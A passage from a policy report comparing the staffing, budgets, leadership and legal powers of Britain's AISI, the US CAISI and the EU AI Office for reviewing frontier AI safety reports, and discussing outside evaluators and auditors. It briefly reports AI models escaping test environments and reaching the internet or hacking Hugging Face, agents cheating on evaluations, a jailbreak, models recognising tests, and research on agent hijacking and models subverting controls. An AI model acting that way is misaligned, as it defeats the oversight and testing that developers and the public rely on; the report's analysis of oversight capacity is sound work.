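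The timing partly excuses AISI, which changed departments in July and directors in August. De Zoete had been in the post for only a few weeks. The committee does not seem to have resented the episode, since it praised AISI's work in its November report. But answering a committee's request for a meeting does not take rare technical skill, and by then AISI had many staff who were not researchers.

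## Staffing of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI has a much smaller staff than AISI, although most of the leading developers are American. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's workforce at more than three times CAISI's. NIST's careers page describes CAISI's six teams but doesn't give their sizes, so the total has to be estimated. CAISI had roughly 30 people if Transformer was counting only AISI's technical staff of just over 100, or roughly 60 if it was counting everyone at AISI, assuming AISI had about 200 people in all.

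### $10 million or $55 million

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI receives $10 million a year. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that helps people find grants, puts its funding at $55 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September.

The law supports the lower figure. The Congressional Record's *Volume 172, Number 5* (2026) prints the spending act, which gives NIST a single sum of about $1.25 billion for research and services, has no line for CAISI, and relies on an explanatory statement to divide the money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes that statement, which sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research across NIST and "up to $10,000,000" of it for work through CAISI. Cummings's own breakdown also gives CAISI only $10 million. Because $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend less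 on CAISI.

CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because the center also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology.

The loan probably explains why published comparisons with Britain differ. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, which fits AISI's planned average of £60 million a year (about $81 million) and CAISI's regular budget of $10 million. Transformer wrote that AISI had almost six times as much as CAISI, which fits the £66 million on AISI's website (about $89 million) and the $15 million CAISI has with the loan. If the Treasury's extra £120 million raises AISI's average to £90 million a year, AISI will have about 12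 times CAISI's regular budget.

### Seventeen tasks for about 30 people

The seventeen tasks in the AI Action Plan range from national security evaluations to comparisons of American and foreign AI. CAISI has fewer than two people per task with 30 staff, and about three and a half with 60. Split equally, the $10 million would provide about $588,000 per task, slightly less than three salaries at CAISI's pay ceiling, with nothing left for computing.

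These averages understate the workload because many of the tasks are ongoing. CAISI has to update its national security evaluations as models improve, and it chairs a taskforce on the subject that includes the NSA and the Energy Department. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) listed three agreements with frontier developers that let CAISI test models before and after release and try to break their safeguards. CAISI had also received about 400 responses to a request for information on securing AI agents, or about 13 for each of its 30 staff members.

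CAISI then took on more work, announcing agreements on 5 May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a description of these agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. CAISI seems to have continued testing, since its careers page still mentioned voluntary partnerships with leading companies at the end of September.

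On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Republican Senator Budd noted in a letter to two White House officials that the order gave the main jobs to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency (Budd, 2026). These agencies were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which models the review should cover. Two months later, five Democratic senators were still asking what CAISI's role would be (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

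Few of CAISI's duties concern alignment, and none of its teams specialises in it. The six teams cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. The agent security team does study reward hacking, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, is a former alignment lead at OpenAI. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But CAISI is small, so it may have nobody else with comparable experience to check Christiano's reading of a developer's alignment evidence.

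### Leadership and hiring

After Collin Burns's appointment fell through in April, the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall to lead CAISI. Fall had spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to MeriTalk. He had long experience managing government science, whereas Burns had worked on frontier models.

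Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, also became acting director of CAISI. Axios' *Scoop* reported that, according to the department, Fall's appointment had always been temporary and Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. The department expected to announce a new director in the coming weeks.

If Raman was already reviewing candidates, the resignation was probably not a surprise, although Raman had led NIST for only 20 days when the news broke. The department's earlier statements are little evidence that the job was temporary from the start. When announcing the appointment, the department said Fall brought the leadership needed to ensure that America "leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models". The passage quoted in Fortune (2026) contains no time limit.

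The search also took longer than the department had expected. On 8 November, 16 weeks after the resignation became public, CAISI still had no permanent director, and Raman was running it alongside the rest of NIST. CAISI's $10 million budget is about half of 1 per cent of NIST's $1.85 billion.

In late 2025 NIST invited a wide range of AI experts to work with CAISI. By 30 September 2026 none of CAISI's six teams was hiring. The applied systems team did take part in a research associateship programme, run through the National Academies, that accepts applications twice a year. The hiring pause may have been short, because 30 September was the last day of the fiscal year and CAISI may have been waiting for its next budget. But the Associated Press reported in November that people had left the centre, without saying how many.

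A hiring pause is especially damaging if staff don't stay long. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July that he wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty". If everyone in a staff of 30 stayed for two years, CAISI would have to recruit 15 people a year to remain the same size.

### What CAISI achieved

CAISI has still produced a lot of work. In April 2026 it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. In July CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. They found that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development", according to a passage Khanna quotes in his August letter. Khanna also cites a researcher's report that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet.

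These evaluations are good evidence that CAISI's staff can test a model's abilities and safeguards quickly. They are weaker evidence that CAISI could challenge an American developer's safety report. The Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI didn't need their developers' cooperation and had no company's argument to assess.

CAISI also builds its own tests. To study how attackers hijack AI agents, it made a replica of Google's office software and used AI models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then built a system that searches for new attacks and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. According to NIST's March briefing, standard security tests often overstate how safe models are against attackers who adapt.

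Some of CAISI's research is useful for judging alignment. It has published a study of how agents cheat on evaluations to get higher scores, a form of reward hacking. Another publication argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. A reviewer could use both to decide how much to trust the numbers in a safety report.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI would likely find fewer because its team is smaller. But its agreements also provide for sharing results confidentially, so it may have found weaknesses that the companies didn't publicly attribute to it.

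### The halt to evaluation reports

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether, but NIST lists several newer publications. They include the assessment of GLM-5.2, the joint test of Kimi K3 and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. NIST also lists guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing, and a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on measuring how much AI improves people's performance.

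All the models named in these newer entries are Chinese. The latest entry about testing a model before release covers a joint exercise with AISI from when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. Outsiders therefore can't see what CAISI has found in the American models it now tests, or judge how well it tested them.

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models seem to have narrowed too. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether these models reflect Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cited a press report that CAISI's latest evaluations had omitted this subject. He asked the Commerce Department to explain by 1 September why it was omitted and whether CAISI would test for it in future.

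Budd, the Republican senator, had objected in June. He supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and businesses. CAISI could publish its methods and general conclusions without the dangerous details, so the risk of helping attackers wouldn't justify withholding every result on American models.

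### Closer ties to the White House

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. According to the senators' letter, the government cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards).

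CAISI, which belongs to the department that gave the order, would be a natural choice to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier and that Fall was briefed on the model's abilities, but that the evaluations had little influence. The outcome depended mainly on a contest among political officials, business leaders and outside advisers.

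This episode supports the more hopeful view of CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House, that closer ties bring influence and money. Specialists may have more influence on such decisions when their findings reach the White House directly than when they report only through NIST.

Critics worry about CAISI's independence. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in the public interest.

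The record up to November gave the critics more support. The White House had objected to one director because of where he used to work, and the administration had limited what CAISI could publish. CAISI's budget was still $10 million a year. None of this shows that anyone altered a test result, and the evidence for the reporting line comes from two anonymous sources. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

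The effect probably depends on how much control the White House has over CAISI's work. If CAISI sends its completed findings to the White House and NIST to read together, the link increases CAISI's influence. If the White House can choose what CAISI tests or approve its conclusions, a developer with good political connections might avoid an unfavourable finding.

### Proposals to enlarge CAISI and put it into law

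CAISI has no statute of its own, so an administration could restructure or abolish it without an act of Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* on 18 June 2026 to give it a statutory basis. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill tracker, shows five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors and lists the committee vote as the latest action.

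The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress could still give CAISI $10 million. Obernolte thought $20 million was too little and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Transformer also reports that a procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would also let CAISI hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules on federal appointments and pay. Each could earn as much as the vice president's salary, roughly $290,000. That is below the bottom of Anthropic's range for alignment researchers in San Francisco, but about $90,000 more than CAISI could pay in 2026. Paying all 15 the maximum would cost about $4.4 million a year, less than a quarter of the authorised budget.

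Fifteen well-paid experts could greatly improve the work of a centre of 30 people, but the limit would matter more if the budget grew. CAISI's regular funding comes to about $333,000 for each of 30 staff. At that rate, $100 million would pay for 300 people, and only 15 of them, or one in 20, could have the higher pay. Obernolte also proposed removing the limit, but withdrew that amendment too.

The bill would give CAISI some protection against being ignored. Its director would take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But the director would have no fixed term, so a future administration could still remove someone as quickly as Burns was dropped. Publishing evaluations would be optional. CAISI would gain no regulatory powers, and no government body could regulate a developer using information that the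 developer gave CAISI. The law would expire after five years.

Even so, a legal footing might help with recruitment, because candidates would have less reason to fear that the centre will disappear. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do much the same work as now, "but maybe a little bit better".

Support for a larger CAISI is broad. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other signatories, including Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. Kratsios told the House committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", although in January he had stopped short of endorsing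 a law to make it permanent, according to IAPP.

CAISI's tests are voluntary and would remain so under the bill, so OpenAI's support does not mean that it wants to be regulated. Developers may also prefer a competent federal tester to sudden orders like the one in June, which would give them a self-interested reason to support a bigger staff. The public would benefit from better testing too.

A more ambitious proposal, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year and move CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would also license the organisations that audit developers. Obernolte drafted the bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, but most Democrats thought its provision overriding many state AI laws was too broad. Transformer reported in July that the dispute had left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, and that the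 sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, which has supercomputers and national security expertise. The argument for moving it is that the Commerce Department's mission is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding a profitable model unsafe. The committee's bill would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study a move within the department. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

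## Staffing of the EU AI Office

The AI Office already has the permanent legal basis that CAISI's supporters in Congress want for CAISI, and it is the only one of the three public bodies whose work can lead to a fine. At the end of July 2026 it had 145 staff, 38 of them in the unit responsible for the safety of the most capable models. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. It is much less clear how many have worked on alignment.

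### What the staff have to do

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply, and those that sign it file safety reports with the AI Office. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The law still covers Meta, but the Office will probably have to ask it for more information because Meta has not promised reports in the agreed form.

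When a report leaves doubts, staff can demand documents from the developer, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). If the documents are not enough, or the EU's scientific panel raises an alert, staff can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do it. If they find a breach or a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model (Christoph, 2026). The Commission can also interview the developer's employees during an investigation, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

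The Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before evaluating its model or ordering changes. The Commission can then make the developer's promises legally binding and close the matter. This avoids a court case, but someone has to judge whether the promises are worth accepting. For example, a developer might offer to bring its model's misbehaviour rate on a set of ethical dilemmas below 1 per cent. A reviewer who knew Anthropic's research on such dilemmas would also insist on results from tests unlike the training data.

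If a developer challenges a fine in court, the Commission's lawyers will need technical staff to explain why the developer's evidence was inadequate, while the developer can call on the people who built the model. A long case could occupy some of the Office's best reviewers for months.

Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission also had a larger team for that law, with experience of enforcing competition rules. So if the AI Office issues no fines before August 2027, that will be only weak evidence that it lacks staff.

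### How many people enforce the rules

Counts of the Office's enforcement staff in mid-2026 range from about 35 to 72, mostly because they cover different units. The table shows how the figures have changed. Its sources are Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* for May 2025, Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* for June 2026, and Transformer and Soares.

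| Date | Whole Office | Safety unit | Compliance unit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 100 | Not given | Not given | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Not given | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 | Not given | Pisonero Hernández |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 | 34 | Soares |

The safety and compliance units do most of the work on general-purpose models, and together they had 72 people at the end of July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, seems to count only the unit that evaluates models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants firmer enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on it, and she was probably counting the same unit. The safety unit may have lost a few people between June and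 July, or the Commission may have counted them differently.

About half of the EU AI Office's staff do work other than enforcement. They sit in four units that, according to the European Commission, deal with robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for the good of society. The headline figure of 145 staff is therefore about twice the size of the enforcement team.

The Associated Press reported on 31 July, in a story carried by ABC News, that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. But a Commission official had told Soares that these posts were only proposed and depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so nobody could have filled them by July. The safety unit also had 38 staff, which may have caused some of the confusion. The roughly 40 contract posts that the Commission expects during 2027 may be largely the same jobs as the 38 proposed.

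In November 2025 the Office planned to hire another 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a scheme for testing new AI products under supervision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). An amendment to the AI Act has since centralised some enforcement by giving the Office sole oversight of AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*), six days before the Office's powers over model developers did.

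Outsiders have proposed much larger teams. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. If the Commission fills all 38 proposed posts and loses nobody, the two units will have 110 people.

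### Alignment experience and files per reviewer

The June figures came from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Replying to a Polish member of the European Parliament, she described most of the safety unit's 38 staff as technical, "particularly in cybersecurity", which implies at least 20 technical people. A rough check on that number is Transformer's report that the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the whole Office in 2024.

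Neither number is a count of alignment researchers. The three early recruits whom Transformer named came from employers that do relevant research, but they may not have worked on alignment there, and three people are too few to say much about the other 35 or so. Security specialists are well placed to judge whether someone could steal a model or use it to break into a network, but they might not notice that a developer had trained its model on cases resembling the alignment test.

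In a hypothetical year, ten developers under the strictest rules might each send four new or revised safety reports, for a total of 40. With 25 technical reviewers, each would handle an average of 1.6 reports if one person reviewed each report, or eight if five people did.

The load is heavier for the few people who can judge alignment evidence. If five of the 25 can do it and each file needs two of them, so that one can check the other, each specialist handles 16 files a year, or about one every three weeks. Each file also takes more work than reading a report as long as Google's. Recruiting three more specialists would cut the load to ten files each a year. Hiring another 20 lawyers or security experts would not reduce the specialists' load, though it could speed up other parts of the review.

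Touzet proposes that the Office concentrate on the few providers that develop the most capable models. If it looked closely at only five of the ten developers, each alignment specialist would have eight files a year. This is probably the best use of a small team, although it would leave the other five developers' claims mostly unchecked.

### Two senior posts that stayed empty

The Commission inaugurated the Office on 29 May 2024 with a head, Lucilla Sioli, and leaders for all but one unit. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported in June that the Office still lacked a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. These were the posts most closely concerned with judging frontier models.

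The Commission at first looked for a lead scientific adviser among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ anyone suitable. They pointed out that within three months of its founding, Britain's institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier developers. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano in a similar time. The AI Office had filled neither of its two posts after more than 100 days.

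The comparison is a little unfair, because AISI and its American counterpart had no law to enforce and could devote themselves to research. Britain also gave its institute an initial £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. But AISI's early growth fits Petropoulos and Reddel's warning that the Office would struggle to attract scientists without a well-qualified person to lead them.

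The Commission advertised the adviser's post in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications, but by May 2025 it had not chosen anyone. Kroet reported that it preferred a European. It had reason to be cautious about choosing a non-European, because in 2023 it had picked an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief competition economist, and she withdrew after politicians including the French president, Emmanuel Macron, objected.

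The AI Office filled the post of safety unit head first. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the choice on 19 December 2025, almost 19 months after the office's inauguration. Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy, which is useful for steering a case through the Commission but is not experience in training or testing models.

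The adviser's post took even longer to fill. By 1 August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, about 19 months after applications closed and 26 months after the Office opened. Abate is an Oxford professor who studies how to verify and control systems whose behaviour is partly random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The European Commission also lists Abate, who is Italian, as a member of its scientific panel.

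Abate's field is close to one of the central questions in a safety report, which is what tests can establish about a model's behaviour in situations they did not cover. Expertise in that field is not the same as experience of training frontier models, which Irving brought to AISI and Christiano to CAISI. Because of the long vacancy, the Office also had no lead scientist for nearly a year after developers' duties and the code of practice took effect in August 2025, while it was preparing to enforce them.

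### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were harder to answer than the title suggests. Mätzler also wrote that the Office had "done its homework", which is mildly encouraging, though a firm that sells help with EU rules has an interest in making the regulator look formidable.

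Virkkunen confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored earlier informal questions. It sent questions about safety to only some developers of the most advanced models, and Virkkunen did not name them. The Commission left others out because it had already been in close contact with them.

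*AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) had reported that the Office was expected to begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. Most of the requests concerned copyright, however, so the Office had far fewer than 30 new safety files to read that autumn.

Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. A unit strong in cybersecurity can assess many of the answers. None of these questions is directly about whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends. But Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their special duties under the Act, and those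 answers may contain evidence about alignment.

If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine. An evasive or incomplete reply is harder to deal with, because a reviewer first has to recognise what is missing.

### The Commission's defence

Virkkunen's June reply addressed doubts about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models. The doubts followed revelations about Anthropic's Mythos. Besides the headcount, she pointed to help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos. She also said that from August companies would have to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. Since then the Office has gained its scientific adviser and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts.

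A team of security specialists made sense for the Office, because several of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 involved models breaking into computer systems. The team is fairly good evidence that the Office can deal with hacking, but weaker evidence that it can judge alignment, for which access alone is not enough. In November the Office was still seeking experts' input on "embedded evaluations" of the riskiest models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

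Criticism continued after enforcement began. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quoted Voss as saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. It also summarised a New York Times investigation which found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement. Recruitment cannot solve another problem the investigation identified, which is that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. It was therefore unclear how far the Office could act when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face.

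### The case for a separate agency

Some critics want to take enforcement away from the Commission altogether. On 1 September 2026, Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reported one such call. Two weeks later Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe’s Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, argued that the Commission has to police technology companies while courting the governments of the countries they come from. (Zenner advises Voss, but was writing in a personal capacity.)

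Most frontier AI developers are American, and the Commission that regulates them also negotiates trade with Washington. This gives it a reason to be lenient with OpenAI or Anthropic, even if its reviewers have strong evidence against them. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". An independent agency could also face such pressure, but it would have no trade deal to protect.

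Zenner and Koomen's evidence of poor enforcement is less relevant to frontier models. They count 315 bodies enforcing 171 digital laws, and criticise Ireland's data protection regulator for dismissing 99.93 per cent of complaints without a substantive decision. The EU avoided that problem for general-purpose models by giving the Commission the power to enforce the rules across the EU.

A separate agency would help close the expertise gap mainly if it could set its own pay and hiring rules, which independence does not guarantee. Fusion for Energy and the European Defence Agency are separate bodies but use the Commission's pay scale. Lawmakers would have to write an exemption. One precedent is the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks and sets its own terms of employment.

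Such an exemption need not cost much. AISI's top salary of £145,000 (about €166,000) is about €96,000 more than the AI Office pays a new specialist with ten years' experience. Paying 20 people the difference would cost about €1.9 million a year, or 4 per cent of the Office's starting budget. This would let the Office compete with AISI for the same researchers, although developers would still pay more.

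The stronger objection to an agency is the time it would take to set one up. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the powers over developers began more than five years later. A new agency would need its own law, a location and a director, and some current staff might leave rather than move to it, so the reform could make the shortage worse for several years.

The Commission could get some of the benefits sooner by keeping the Office where it is and asking lawmakers to approve an allowance for scarce technical skills, like the one AISI pays. It could also recruit a few specialists from outside the EU without a new law, because its employment conditions for contract staff already allow exceptions to the citizenship rule.

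## Outside evaluators, auditors and AI tools as substitutes for staff

AISI, CAISI and the AI Office could partly make up for their shortage of alignment experts with part-time academics, auditors whom the developers hire, or AI models that read transcripts. But an official who can't judge a developer's safety report usually can't judge an auditor's report about it either.

The table shows who does what under each arrangement. The last row comes from aviation, where a regulator has tried delegation on a large scale.

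| Substitute | Who judges the evidence | Who pays | What the public body must still understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Independent experts with other jobs | The EU | Which questions to ask |
| Evaluations under contract | A research group or company | The public body | How to specify the tests, and whether the contractor ran them well |
| Auditors under the White House accord | A firm that the developer chooses | The developer | What the auditor did not examine |
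| Accredited auditors (proposed) | An auditor that a central body assigns | Developers, through a fee | Who is good enough to accredit |
| Free resources from developers | The public body's own staff | The developers | Everything, since the gift is mainly computing and access |
| AI auditors | An AI model, then whoever reads its findings | Whoever runs the model | When the AI is wrong |
| Delegation to company staff | The company's employees | The company | Which decisions are too new or too dangerous to delegate |

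### The EU's scientific panel and contractors

The AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the Commission. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*, its 60 members began two-year terms in early June 2026, and their subjects include systemic risks, evaluation methods and the classification of models. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

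Panel members must be independent of all AI providers, so nobody who works for a frontier developer can serve. This rule makes their advice more credible but excludes most people with recent experience of training frontier models. The members also have little time. If each of the 60 members gave the panel ten days a year, they would contribute 600 days in total, slightly less than three full-time jobs. If a quarter of them could judge alignment evidence, that group would supply about eight months of one person's work a year.

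The panel is therefore better suited to hard questions than to routine reading. A statistician might settle a question in an afternoon that would take the Office's staff weeks. But the staff have to notice the question first. If they don't realise that a developer trained its model on cases like those in the test, they have no reason to ask the panel about it.

The AI Office also contracts out evaluations. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, split into six lots, including ones on cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over a model. The average lot, €1.5 million, would pay nine researchers AISI's top salary for a year. Probably the best reason to use contractors is that they can pay more than the EU scale and hire researchers whom the Office can't employ because they aren't EU citizens.

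Someone at the Office still has to specify the tests and judge the results. A contractor could run every test correctly and learn little because the model recognised them all as tests. Unless the Office's staff know to ask for transcripts, they would accept the reassuring scores.

### The auditors that six American companies agreed to hire

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord on AI in September 2026, and in December they set dates for carrying it out. Reuters reported that they had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls, including those meant to monitor alignment, by 31 January 2027.

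Duball describes the voluntary safety accord between the White House and major AI developers as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The developers are to hire auditors to monitor model safety, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company aims to have an independent committee of its own board review compliance. None of the deadlines Stan lists requires anyone in government to read an audit.

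The accord also doesn't specify who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it sets no qualifications, doesn't define independence and has no rules on conflicts of interest. An evaluator could agree to a narrow scope, issue a favourable report and let readers mistake it for a judgement on the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the objection is sound. A firm experienced in auditing company procedures could confirm that a developer had run all its alignment tests, yet not know whether the tests measured anything. Developers have little reason to improve their work for an auditor who can't judge its quality.

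### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI started bringing in outside evaluators before the December deadlines. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people. The consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, are also evaluating Anthropic's models.

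Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity, and Accenture expects to invest the same, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's share alone comes to $200 million a year, 20 times CAISI's regular budget. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, although Anthropic said when it announced the partnership that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Four weeks after the announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It seems doubtful that Accenture meets the condition on dependence.

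OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is close to what a government reviewer would want to know.

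Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit what the public will learn. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

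In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme fell far short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching any conclusion. Apollo has the right to explain what it could not see, but this helps a public body only if someone there can tell whether the missing part would have changed the result.

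Outside evaluators sometimes contradict a developer. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR read the argument and some unpublished material, and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Governments need this kind of judgement. This one cost them nothing, and reviewers at all three public bodies can use it.

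### Who can supply the work

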